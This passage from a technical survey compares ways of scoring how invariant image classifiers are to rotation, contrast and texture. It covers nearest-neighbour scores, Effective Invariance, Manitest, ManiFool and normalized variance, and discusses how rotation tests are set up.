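These differences change the score. If all six copies serve as queries, the rotated copies of B and C, at 0.60 and 0.62, are each other's nearest neighbours, and the score falls to 4.5/6, or 0.75. If an image also cannot be its own neighbour, only one of its two neighbours can be a copy of the same original, so no query can score above 0.5, and the average is 0.33.

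Wang and colleagues report several scores of exactly 1, which rules out the last version, because the highest possible score with five transformations and no self-matches would be 0.8. It is less clear which images they used as queries. The replication scripts are available only on request, through the PyPI page for their software package, *AlignReg*.

The scores themselves contain a clue. Each one is a whole number of matches divided by the number of places to fill, which is the number of classes times the queries per class times the neighbours per query. In the appendix of the 2020 paper, every texture and rotation score is a multiple of 1/2,500. The contrast scores are all multiples of 1/3,000, if we allow for dropped decimals. Two arrangements fit these totals:

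- **Ten images per class, with every copy as a query and always five neighbours.** There are 10 × 50 × 5 places for texture and rotation, and 10 × 60 × 5 for contrast.
- **Fifty images per class, with only the unmodified images as queries and t neighbours.** There are 10 × 50 × 5 places for texture and rotation, and 10 × 50 × 6 for contrast.

The first arrangement is more likely because it also explains two odd scores discussed below. Both arrangements are inferences from the arithmetic. The 2022 paper describes using all the test images of a class, about a thousand for each MNIST digit, but several of its MNIST scores exactly match the printed 2020 scores. These matching scores probably come from the same small samples.

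### Only the order of the distances counts

Suppose a second classifier gives less confident outputs for A, B and C, with every probability ten times closer to 0.5. The upright images have probabilities of 0.540, 0.530 and 0.520, and the rotated ones 0.538, 0.510 and 0.512. Rotation changes each output by only a tenth as much as before, but the score is still 0.83 because it depends only on the ranks of the distances, which are the same.

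In the 2020 paper's MNIST check, ranks and distances diverged. Wang and colleagues repeated the check in a harder setting, where half of the images were copies of the other half rotated by 15 degrees, so almost every image had a near-duplicate. The table gives the share of images whose nearest neighbour was their own copy, and the total distance between images and their copies.

| Training | Own copy nearest, standard | Own copy nearest, harder | Total distance, standard | Total distance, harder |
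|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.5% | 0.1% | 217,968 | 66,058 |
| Augmentation | 15.2% | 2.1% | 42,237 | 28,122 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 99.9% | 71.1% | 1,084 | 4,287 |

For the first two networks, the share of images with their own copy nearest fell in the harder setting. This happened even though the outputs for images and their copies were closer together, which would normally suggest more invariance. The share can fall because a near-duplicate's output may be closer to the image's than the copy's is, even when the outputs move very little.

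*Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019) defines an earlier score that also compares an image's copy with other images, but uses the distances themselves. The score is based, in effect, on the ratio of the typical distance between an image and its copy to the distance between different images. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if the network's activations for the image and the copy are identical. Wang and colleagues' score can reach 1 even if the outputs change, provided that they change by less than the gaps between images.

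Those movements can even change the label. Suppose B's probabilities were 0.52 upright and 0.48 rotated, and those of the other two images stayed the same. Each image's nearest neighbour would then be its own copy, so the score would be 1, but B's label would change and label agreement would be 67 per cent.

The order of the copies within the t places does not affect the score either. With five transformations, an image whose own copies are in places 1, 2 and 3 scores 0.6, and so does one whose copies are in places 1, 4 and 5. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* names this as a weakness of R-precision and recommends MAP@R instead, which adds up the precision at each place that holds a correct item and divides the sum by the number of places. With MAP@R, the first image still gets 0.6, but the second gets (1 + 2/4 + 3/5)/5, or 0.42.

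### The number of transformations and of images

Unlike robust accuracy and label agreement, the nearest-neighbour score can rise when a tester adds a transformation to the set, even one that does almost nothing. Suppose we add a one-degree tilt to the worked example, and it leaves all three upright outputs unchanged. Each image now has three places to fill. A and C fill all three and B fills two, so the score rises from 0.83 to 0.89.

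The floor also depends on t, so a score of 0.5 is the worst normal result with two transformations but well above the floor with five. Subtracting the floor and dividing by the remaining range gives

(s − 1/t) / (1 − 1/t)

The score is the share of places after the first in the nearest-neighbour ranking that hold the image's own copies. In the worked example it is 0.67, because two of the three upright images had their own rotated copy nearest.

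Adding a perfectly invariant image can also lower the overall score, even though the classifier has not changed. Suppose a fourth image, D, has a probability of 0.89 both upright and rotated, so it scores 1. D's output lies between A's two outputs, so A's nearest neighbour is now a copy of D, and A's score drops to 0.5. The overall score falls from 0.83 to 0.75.

With more images in a class, fewer matches occur by luck. If the outputs were random and each image could still find itself, the expected score would be

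(1/t) × (1 + (t − 1)² / (nt − 1))

With five transformations, the chance score is 0.265 for ten images per class and 0.201 for a thousand. The MNIST network without augmentation scored 0.206 on rotation, which is below chance for ten or even fifty images per class. Its outputs must therefore have grouped the digits partly by angle, so that a tilted 7 was closer to other tilted 7s than to its upright original.

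### Telling images of one class apart

A high score requires the classifier to keep images of the same class distinguishable, because each copy has to be closer to its original than to any other image, including those of the same class. Classification doesn't require this, so a classifier could give every 7 the same output, whatever its angle, and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly invariant. The Wasserstein distance would then be zero, but the nearest-neighbour score would depend on how the program breaks ties, which the published algorithm doesn't specify.

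Ordinary training tends to draw a network's activations for images of the same class closer together. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that the variation in last-layer activations within each class shrank relative to the variation between classes as training went on. The logits are a weighted sum of these activations, so they draw together as well. The paper measured this on training images, and test images may vary more. Still, the closer together a network puts the members of a class, the smaller the differences that determine its score.

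A program that searches for copies of a particular photograph needs outputs that identify the photograph and not only its class. A low score may be harmless for a program that uses only the class label.

### A stable classifier at the floor

One of the consistency penalties that Wang and colleagues tried uses a discriminator, a small extra network that learns to tell the classifier's outputs for original images from those for transformed ones. The classifier learns to produce outputs that the discriminator cannot tell apart. On the MNIST contrast test in the 2022 paper, this classifier had a robust accuracy of 97.7 per cent, which means that the label stayed the same under all six contrast changes for at least 97.7 per cent of the images. Its invariance score was 20.0 out of 100.

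The network without augmentation scored 20.7 on the same test, which is about as bad as the other network's score. But its robust accuracy was only 26.0 per cent, while the other network's was nearly perfect.

In the 2020 paper, the discriminator method scored 0.2000 (20.0%) on this test, close to the nominal floor of 16.7% for six transformations. If the program always retrieved five neighbours, as the arithmetic above suggests, the actual floor is 20.0%, and no image in the sample had any of its altered copies among its nearest neighbours.

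The effect of contrast on logits could explain this. Suppose dividing the pixel values by four also divides the logits by four. Two images of a 7 whose leading logits are 12 and 11 at full contrast then have leading logits of 3 and 2.75 at quarter contrast. If their other logits are zero, the two full-contrast images are 1 apart, but each is more than 8 away from its own dim copy. Each image is therefore closest to the other 7 at the same contrast, even though all four images have the label 7.

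The discriminator may not correct such grouping, because it compares the outputs for originals and copies as two sets. The classifier can defeat it by making the sets look alike, without keeping each copy's output near that of its own original. The formal definition has the same weakness, since the Wasserstein distance allows any pairing between the two sets.

### A collapsed classifier above it

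The opposite case comes from the MNIST texture test in the 2020 paper. One network trained with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence had an accuracy of 9.8 per cent on unmodified images, in the worst case, and on stronger texture changes outside the transformation set. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 980 are zeros, so the network almost certainly labelled every image as 0.

The collapsed network's invariance score was 0.28. The discriminator method scored 0.26 on the same test, with a robust accuracy of 98.9 per cent, so it ranked below a useless network. If the collapsed network's outputs were all identical, the formal definition would have rated it perfectly invariant. Label agreement gives a perfect score to a classifier that ignores its input, so the low score is an advantage in that respect. But the value of 0.28 need not reflect anything about the network.

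A score of 0.28 may come entirely from the order in which the program lists the images. Suppose each class has ten images, and the program stores the five copies of each image together. When all distances are equal, it takes the query itself first and then fills the other four places from the top of the list. For a query from the first image, all five places go to copies of that image, so the score is 1. For a query from any of the other nine images, the places go to the query itself and four copies of the first image, so the score is 0.2. The average is (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.28.

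The same failure probably affects a result in the 2022 paper. For the Kullback–Leibler penalty on MNIST texture, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 76.0 with a spread of 34, from three training runs. Two runs at 100 and one at 28 would give an average of 76 and a standard deviation of 33.9. The accuracy, 68.7 per cent with a spread of 41, also fits one run at 9.8 per cent and two at about 98. This is an inference from the averages, but if it is right, the method worked in two runs and collapsed in the third, and no run scored near 76.

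The test uses the L1 distance, but Wang and colleagues report that other distance functions can change the scores while barely changing the ranking of the training methods. That supports using the score to compare methods on the same images and transformations. The score still depends on t and on class size, and individual cases could still be sensitive to the choice of distance. In the example of the two 7s, cosine distance would put all four copies at distance zero from one another, because it depends only on the direction of the logits, not their length.

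## What other invariance scores exist, and when do they disagree?

The nearest-neighbour score compares an image's copies with other images of its class. Other scores use the predicted labels, the probabilities, the size of the transformation or the network's internal features. These scores can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders, even when all of them are calculated correctly.

### Agreement and flips

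Label agreement, G, compares the label of every transformed copy with the label of the original. A tester can also line the copies up in order and compare each one with the copy before it. ImageNet-P, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, does this with short sequences of frames in which, for example, a photograph gradually rotates. With m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

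FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) × number of adjacent frames with different predicted labels

Noise frames have no natural order, so the benchmark compares each one with the first frame instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's flip probability by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and call the result the flip rate. Elsewhere, "flip rate" often means the share of copies whose label differs from the original's.

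These two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose a sequence has 31 frames, and the label changes from "dog" to "cat" at frame 17 and stays there. Half of the frames after the first disagree with it, but only one of the 30 adjacent pairs differs, so the flip probability is 3.3 per cent. If the label instead alternates at every frame, half of the frames after the first still disagree with it, but the flip probability is 100 per cent. G counts both sequences as failures. The flip probability is the best of the three for detecting flicker, which matters in video, but it stays low when a classifier switches to a wrong label once and never switches back.

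Flip probability also depends on the step size. If a tester halves the angle between frames and doubles the number of frames, the sequence with one change in prediction will have about half the flip probability, though the classifier is the same.

All these scores use only predicted labels, so, like G, they don't measure whether a label is right or how close it came to changing.

### Distances between probabilities

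Probability-based scores detect movement that leaves the label in place. The L1 distance used in the nearest-neighbour score is one option. The Kullback–Leibler divergence behind the invariance error of Rahman and colleagues is another, but its value depends on which output comes first. If the probabilities change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40), it is 0.46 with the original first and 1.18 with the transformed copy first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both outputs, p and q, with their midpoint m:

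JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

A lower value means more invariance. None of these distances depends on which class comes first.

Deng and colleagues designed Effective Invariance (EI) to correct this. Let ŷ and p̂ be the predicted label and its probability for the original image, and ŷₜ and p̂ₜ the same for the transformed copy. Then

EI = √(p̂ₜ × p̂) if ŷₜ = ŷ, and EI = 0 otherwise

The score for a test set is the average over its images. For rotation, Deng and colleagues use only 90, 180 and 270 degrees, because other angles require interpolation between pixels, which alters the image slightly. They compute EI for each angle and average the three results.

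The next table shows three scores for two cases. In the close call, rotation changes the probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). In the confident case, it changes them from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40).

| Score | Close call | Confident case | More invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 0 | 1 | Confident case |
| L1 distance (lower is better) | 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78 | Close call |
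| Effective Invariance | 0 | √(0.99 × 0.60) = 0.77 | Confident case |

The L1 distance reverses the ranking. Which ranking is useful depends on how the output is used. If a program acts on the label alone, rotation changes what it does in the close call but not in the confident case. If a program passes every image with a confidence below 0.9 to a person, rotation changes what it does only in the confident case, where it handles the upright image itself and passes on the rotated one. In the close call, it passes on both versions.

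EI and label agreement are both higher for the same case here. But if the probabilities are (0.51, 0.49) both before and after rotation, EI is only 0.51, even though the output hasn't changed. That is lower than the 0.77 for the confident case, where rotation moved each probability by 0.39. EI and label agreement can also rank two classifiers differently. If one keeps its label on 90 per cent of the images, always with a confidence of 0.6, its EI is 0.54. If the other keeps its label on only 70 per cent, always with a confidence of 0.95, its EI is about 0.67, which is higher even though it changes its label three times as often.

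Deng and colleagues deliberately treat confidence as part of invariance. High confidence is reasonable to want from a classifier, but EI combines it with label agreement in one number. A low EI can mean that the predicted labels change or that the classifier's confidence is low, and a tester also needs to measure label agreement to tell which. EI also gives a nearly perfect score to a classifier that predicts the same class with a probability close to 1 for every input.

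The paper illustrates EI with two four-class examples in which the label stays the same. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.076 for the confident example and 0.019 for the less confident one, so by that measure the less confident one is more invariant. EI reverses the ranking, with printed values of 0.630 and 0.112. But with four classes, the highest probability is at least 0.25, so EI cannot be as low as 0.112 when the labels agree. The printed values may be the products of the two confidences before the square root. The scores would then be about 0.79 and 0.33, and the ranking would be the same.

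### The smallest transformation that changes the label

The scores above all depend on which transformations the tester puts in the set. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, instead measure how far an image has to be transformed before its label changes. The score for an image I is

Δ(I) = smallest value of d(e, τ) / ‖I‖ among transformations τ that change the predicted label

Here e is the identity, d is a distance between transformations, and ‖I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The classifier's score is the average of Δ over many images, and a higher score means more invariance.

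The distance d is hard to choose. Fawzi and Frossard consider transformations that combine shifts, rotations and changes of scale, so they would have to decide how many pixels of shift equal one degree of rotation. Comparing the pixels before and after doesn't work well either, because the pixel difference stops growing once a small object no longer overlaps its old position. A slight shift can then have the same distance as a long shift with a rotation.

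They solve this by measuring distance along a path of gradual transformations, adding up the pixel differences at each tiny step. The distance is the total for the shortest such path, called a geodesic.

For rotation alone, the distance is the angle multiplied by a rate that depends on the image, because each further degree changes the pixels by the same total amount, apart from effects at the image's border. The rate is higher for an image with fine detail, because its pixels change more with each degree. If the classifier's label changes at 20 degrees for both a sharp photograph and a blurred one, the sharp one gets the higher score. This makes it risky to compare scores across datasets or to read them as angles.

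Manitest finds the smallest transformation with a search called fast marching:

1. Lay a grid over the possible transformations, and give the identity a distance of zero.
2. Select the unvisited grid point with the smallest distance so far.
3. Apply that transformation and classify the image. If the label has changed, stop and report the distance.
4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring grid points and return to step 2.

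The search works with any classifier because it uses only predicted labels. Fawzi and Frossard's grid has steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for scale. If an image is only rotated, the search would therefore miss an error that occurs at 4 degrees but disappears by 9. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so the search becomes slow when it combines several kinds of transformation.

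*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces the grid with ManiFool, a method that follows the classifier's gradient. The gradient shows which pixel changes would most quickly reduce the leading class's advantage over a rival. Most such changes don't correspond to any rotation or shift, so ManiFool applies the small geometric transformation whose effect on the pixels is closest to those changes. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. It does this separately for each likely rival class and keeps the smallest transformation it finds.

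This method is faster but requires access to the network's gradients, and it can miss a smaller transformation in another direction. Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST images. The table gives the average score and the average time per image.

| Transformations | Manitest score | ManiFool score | Manitest time | ManiFool time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.54 | 1.68 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s |
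| Shift and rotation | 1.33 | 1.40 | 23.9 s | 3.6 s |
| Shift and scale | 1.32 | 1.41 | 34.6 s | 6.2 s |
| Shift, rotation and scale | 1.25 | 1.26 | 29.5 s | 3.1 s |

ManiFool's scores are 1 to 9 per cent higher than Manitest's, so it makes the network look slightly more invariant than it is. Both scores are lowest when the search can combine all three kinds of transformation, because a wider choice can only make it easier to find a transformation that changes the label.

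Kanbak and colleagues also define a score for random transformations, which is the smallest distance at which at least half of them change the label. On ImageNet, this score correlated with the ManiFool score, but the two ranked the networks slightly differently. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the older VGG networks under random transformations, but the ManiFool ranking was different. The scores can disagree because a network can be stable in most directions and still have one in which a small change alters the label.

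An average of smallest distances can also hide a minority of images whose labels change under small transformations. Suppose one classifier changes its label at 10 degrees on a tenth of the images and at 90 degrees on the rest, while another changes at 40 degrees on every image. The average angles are 82 and 40 degrees, so the first classifier scores higher. If the set includes every rotation up to 30 degrees, label agreement is 90 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second. If it includes every rotation up to 60 degrees, agreement is 90 per cent for the first and zero for the second. A tester can work out label agreement for any such range from the angles for each image, but not from their average.

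A classifier that always gives the same answer has no score, because no transformation changes its label. The search doesn't check that a transformation preserves the true label. If a classifier reads an upside-down 6 as a 9, the method counts that as a loss of invariance. This matters little when scores are low, because small transformations rarely change the true label.

### Scores for internal features

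The remaining scores are computed from the network's internal features. These features differ in scale from layer to layer, so most of the scores divide the change in features caused by the transformations by the difference in features between images.

Hernández-García and colleagues, in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, calculate one score per layer. In outline it is

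S = 1 − (average distance between copies of one image) / (average distance between different images)

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* applies a similar idea to each activation, meaning a single number computed inside the network. Its values form a table with one row per image and one column per transformation. The transformation variance, TV, is the average variance within the rows. The sample variance, SV, is the average variance within the columns. Their ratio is the normalized variance:

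NV = TV / SV

The score is 0 if the transformations don't change the activation, and 1 if they change it as much as switching to another image does.

We can calculate NV for images A, B and C from the previous section, using the probability of the correct class as the activation. The upright values are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the rotated values are 0.88, 0.60 and 0.62. The row variances are 0.0002, 0.0200 and 0.0032, so TV is 0.0078. The column variances are 0.0100 and 0.0244, so SV is 0.0172. NV is then 0.45, meaning that rotation causes a little under half as much variance as changing the image.

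The previous section also described a less confident classifier, whose probabilities are all ten times closer to 0.5. The table compares the two classifiers on five scores.

| Score | Original classifier | Less confident classifier | Change in apparent invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 100% | 100% | None |
| Average L1 distance | 0.20 | 0.02 | Higher |
| Effective Invariance | 0.75 | 0.52 | Lower |
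| Nearest-neighbour score | 0.83 | 0.83 | None |
| Normalized variance | 0.45 | 0.45 | None |

The two classifiers give the same labels and order the images in the same way. Developers often make a similar change after training, when they rescale a network's logits so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. This rescaling can alter the L1 distance and EI without changing any label.

To validate the normalized variance, *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* trained small convolutional networks on progressively wider ranges of transformations. The measure showed more invariance in the networks with wider training, mainly in their last layers. An older measure, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2009, did not show this pattern, and in many cases it gave lower scores to the networks trained on transformed images. For each activation, it sets a threshold and divides how often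 the activation exceeds it on transformed copies by how often it does so on inputs in general. A third measure, which tests statistically whether the transformations change an activation's average, classed almost every activation as not invariant, so it could not distinguish the networks.

This is good evidence that the normalized variance responds to training, but the check assumes that such training makes the internal features more invariant, which is part of what the measure is meant to test. An activation that hardly varies between images can also distort the measure. Its SV is very small, so a slight response to rotation can produce an enormous ratio, and that one activation can dominate the average for its layer.

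### One network, several kinds of invariance

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measure several parts of a network with one general formula, the empirical equivariance deviation (EED). To measure invariance, they average the outputs for all transformed copies of an image and then calculate how far the individual outputs are from that average:

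EED = average of D(f(g(x)), f̄(x)) over all images x and transformations g

Here f̄(x) is the average output and D is a distance that the tester chooses. Lower values mean more invariance. They apply the formula at three levels:

- **Softmax.** D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With only two transformations, the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
- **Latent space**, the features just before the final classification step. D is either the ordinary straight-line distance or one based on cosine similarity, and they divide the result by the average for different images.
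- **Channels**, the feature maps inside a convolutional network. Here they measure equivariance, by checking whether rotating the image rotates each map in the same way.

They compared ordinary convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated digits with equivariant networks, using eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees. Both kinds were more than 98 per cent accurate. The equivariant networks were more invariant at the softmax level, and also in latent space when measured by straight-line distance. But the ordinary networks were more invariant in latent space when measured by cosine similarity.

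Dividing by the distance between different images probably explains part of this reversal. Without that division, the equivariant networks were also more invariant by cosine similarity. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the equivariant networks kept an image's copies closer together, while the ordinary networks spread different images further apart. Either effect lowers the ratio, which improves the score. For example, if one network places copies 1 unit apart and different images 5 units apart, its ratio is 0.20. If the distances in a second network are 1.5 and 10, its ratio is 0.15, so it scores better although its copies are further apart.

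Kvinge and colleagues found an even larger disagreement for untrained networks, whose weights are still random. These networks were much less invariant than trained ones in latent space, but they were the most invariant of all at the softmax level. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network barely responds to its input, so it gives nearly the same probabilities for every image. EI would probably give such a network a low score because it includes a confidence term. The experiment used nine digit classes, so if the probabilities are almost equal, the highest is only about 0.11. However, the confidence term doesn't help with a network that is confidently wrong about everything.

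The choice of distance also affected a comparison of pretrained models under left–right reflection. SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of the same image, was the most invariant by both distances. But whether DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, ranked above or below two conventionally trained models depended on the distance. Calling one model "more invariant" than another is therefore incomplete without specifying the layer and the distance.

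EED's definition assumes that the transformations form a group, which limits its use in contrast and texture tests. Every change must have an inverse in the set, and any two changes must combine into another in the set. The eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees meet these conditions, but removing fine texture does not, because no later change can restore the texture. A tester could still calculate the same average for changes that don't form a group, but the theory behind EED would no longer apply.

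### Same predictions, different feature scores

Kvinge and colleagues also prove that if a network's features are exactly invariant, so are its outputs, because the final step receives the same numbers each time. The outputs can be invariant even when the features are not, because the final step can map different features to the same output.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, uses this to show that predictions alone do not determine feature invariance. He splits a classifier into a representation h, which turns the image into features, and a head c, which turns the features into a prediction. He then adds extra features q(x) and gives the head a rule to ignore them:

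new features = (h(x), q(x))

new head: c′(u, v) = c(u)

The new classifier gives the same output as the old one for every image, but its features can be more or less invariant than the old one's, depending on q.

Suppose an image has the features (3, 4) upright and (3, 5) when rotated. The features move by 1, and their original length is 5, so the relative movement is 0.20. Adding a third feature that is 0 upright and 2 when rotated raises the relative movement to √5/5, or about 0.45. Adding a feature that is always 12 instead increases the original length to 13 and lowers the relative movement to about 0.08. The classifier head doesn't use the added feature in either case, so its predictions stay the same.

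Sevetlidis did the same with trained networks, using the relative movement averaged over the test images. On CIFAR-10, he added 128 features from a separate model trained to encode the transformation. Accuracy stayed at 93.13 per cent and no logit changed. The average relative movement rose by 0.05 for rotation, 0.08 for horizontal flips, 0.14 for cropping and 0.15 for colour changes. On STL-10, a similar dataset with larger photographs, the rises were between 0.11 and 0.23.

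The score can also fall. Adding a summary of each CIFAR-10 image's colours reduced the movement under rotation by 0.04, making the features look more invariant. Rotation hardly changes an image's colours, so the new features presumably increased the total length without adding much movement.

Dividing by the difference between images, as Hernández-García and colleagues do, would remove the effect of a constant feature, which adds nothing to either distance. It would not solve the general problem, because a feature that identifies the photograph but ignores rotation would still raise their score, and one that encodes the angle would usually lower it.

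Sevetlidis proves that a property of the features follows from the predictions exactly when it is the same for every allowed combination of representation and head that gives those predictions. One way to ensure this for exact invariance is to require that the head never gives the same output for two different sets of features, so that unchanged outputs imply unchanged features. Ordinary classifiers do not guarantee this. A linear head that turns 512 features into ten logits leaves at least 502 independent directions in which the features can move without changing any logit.

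Sevetlidis acknowledges that the examples are artificial, and they don't show that ordinary training fills a network with unused features. He also trained networks by several methods to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Their average accuracies were between 87.7 and 89.0 per cent, but their average relative movement ranged from 0.28 to 0.44. This is weaker evidence about predictions, because the networks had similar accuracies but not identical outputs. The movement also varied considerably between training runs of the same method.

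The result limits what we can learn about a classifier from a feature score. The score describes the features at one layer, and two classifiers that agree on every image can have different scores. To find out whether rotation changes a classifier's decisions, we have to measure its outputs. The feature score matters when someone plans to reuse the features with a new head, for example to classify other objects or search for similar photographs, because the new head may rely on features that the old one ignored.

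### Which question each score answers

| Score | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement, G | On what share of images does the label survive every transformation in the set? | Predicted labels |
| Flip probability | How often does the label change between one small step and the next? | Predicted labels for ordered sequences |
| L1 distance and divergences | How far do the probabilities move? | Probabilities |
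| Effective Invariance | Does the label stay the same, and with how much confidence? | Probabilities |
| Nearest-neighbour score | Are an image's copies closer to it than other images of its class are? | Outputs, and true labels to sort the images |
| Manitest | How large a geometric transformation does it take to change the label? | Predicted labels and a grid search |
| ManiFool | The same, for searches too large for a grid | Gradients |
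| Hernández-García layer score, normalized variance and latent-space EED | How much do the features move, compared with the difference between images? | Internal features |
| Channel EED | Do the feature maps rotate with the image? | Internal features and a group of transformations |

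## How should rotation, contrast and texture tests be set up?

Two rotation tests can give the same classifier very different scores. Engstrom and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted slightly. Its accuracy was 61 per cent when each image got one random transformation and 3 per cent when each got the worst of 775. The choices of angles, padding, pixel formulas and sample size therefore matter about as much as the choice of score.

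### The range of angles

Wang and colleagues rotate images clockwise by 0 to 60 degrees, while Engstrom and colleagues rotate them by up to 30 degrees in either direction. Both ranges span 60 degrees, but they share only the clockwise rotations from 0 to 30 degrees. Robust accuracy on the first range does not measure performance on anticlockwise tilts, which matter for a camera that can lean either way.

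The range also has to stop before the true label changes. If a test on MNIST allows every angle up to 360 degrees, a classifier that reads an upside-down 6 as a 9 and an upside-down 9 as a 6, as a person would, fails on all of these images because the test still counts the original label as correct. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the test images, so the classifier's robust accuracy and label agreement can't exceed about 80 per cent. A classifier that still recognised the turned digits by their original labels would score higher, although this behaviour is undesirable. Traffic signs have the same problem at a quarter turn, when an arrow pointing left becomes an arrow pointing ahead.

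The tester can narrow the range of rotation angles, drop either 6 or 9, or count them as one class. If it is unclear at what angle the original label stops being correct, the tester can have people label a sample of the rotated images and end the range where their labels start to differ from the originals.

### Interpolation and empty corners

A rotated image must fit back onto a square grid of pixels, but most of its points land between grid positions. Bilinear interpolation fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest old ones, which slightly blurs the image. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, point out that, as a result, turning an image by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same pixels as turning it once by 30 degrees. Quarter turns avoid the problem because every pixel lands exactly on a grid position.

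To separate the effect of tilt from that of interpolation blur, a tester can turthe image by 15 degrees and then back. The result is upright but has been interpolated twice. If the label changes on this image too, the error may come mostly from blur rather than tilt.

Rotation also leaves empty corners. For a square image turned by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the empty share of the frame is

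2 sin θ cos θ / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)²

Rotating a square image within its original frame leaves empty corners that cover 10.1 per cent of the frame at 15 degrees, 15.5 per cent at 30, 17.2 per cent at 45 and 15.5 per cent again at 60. More than half of the maximum loss is therefore already present at 15 degrees. Filling the corners with black is invisible on MNIST, where the background is also black, but on photographs it adds four dark triangles that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data.

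Engstrom and colleagues tested how much the filling matters by comparing black corners with corners filled by reflecting the image at its border. The table gives worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with random rotations and shifts.

| Filling in training | Tested with black filling | Tested with mirrored filling |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9% | 40.6% |
| Mirrored | 41.5% | 54.0% |
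| Both, alternating at random | 57.0% | 52.6% |

Using different fillings in training and test lowers robust accuracy by 12 to 19 points, even when the angles and shifts are the same. A paper that reports robust accuracy without naming the filling omits a detail that can change the result by a third.

Filling explains only part of the rotation errors, however. Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it left the frame, and trained standard networks on these images. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure was half that in the ordinary setting.

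Two other set-ups give every copy the same border. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both upright and rotated images, which hides 21.5 per cent of each image. A tester with larger originals can instead rotate first and then cut out a central square with no empty corners. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the square's side can be at most 73 per cent of the original's, which leaves 54 per cent of the area. The upright image needs the same crop, or the test will also measure the effect of zooming in.

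### Grid, random draws or search

Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways to look for a harmful combination of rotation and shift. Their grid has 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations. The gradient search starts at a random combination and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives the percentage accuracy of standard networks.

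| Transformation used for each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random draw | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random draws | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst on the grid of 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random draw, although gradients reliably find harmful pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction.

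They suspect that ManiFool, the gradient method of Kanbak and colleagues, has the same weakness. Kanbak and colleagues had added momentum, which carries the search past small dips, and a search over step lengths, partly to avoid getting stuck, and they report that both made getting stuck less likely in practice.

A recent test on a different task supports the finding about gradients. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) applied rolls of up to 30 degrees to the camera image of a system that estimates position and orientation. A strong gradient attack did no better than random search, while GeoRobust, a global search, found the most harmful angles at every range tested. GeoRobust divides the range into pieces, uses a limit on how fast the output can change to identify which pieces could still contain a worse angle, and searches those next.

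Random draws are cheap but miss rare failures. If a share p of the allowed transformations changes the answer to a wrong one, k independent draws all miss them with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

If 20 per cent of an image's grid points are harmful, ten random draws have an 11 per cent chance of missing them all. The chance rises to 90 per cent if only 1 per cent are harmful. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a small number of harmful grid points, while a sizeable minority had 20 per cent or more. Ten draws will therefore find a harmful point for most images in that minority but for few of the others.

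A coarse grid overstates R for a similar reason. R on a grid counts an image as a success if the classifier is right at all the tested angles, even if it is wrong between them. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 30 per cent of its test images, each only within a band of angles 5 degrees wide, and the bands fall at random places inside the range. The true robust accuracy is 70 per cent. A grid with 15-degree spacing, like that of Wang and colleagues, tests an angle in only one band in three, so it gives 90 per cent. A grid with 2-degree spacing tests an angle in every band and gives 70 per cent.

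On ImageNet, the angles at which a network misclassified an image did not form one continuous range. The network could misclassify a photograph at 12 degrees, classify it correctly at 20 and misclassify it again at 26. Testing only the largest angle can therefore also miss errors at smaller angles.

To check that a grid is fine enough, testers can refine it until R stops falling. Yang and colleagues tried a finer grid of 7,500 combinations in some experiments and found accuracies only slightly lower than on their coarser grid. For rotation alone, a one-degree grid from −30 to 30 degrees needs only 61 runs per image, so there is little reason to use a coarser one. Search methods become worthwhile when a test combines several kinds of change and the grid grows too large.

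### What "contrast" means in each test

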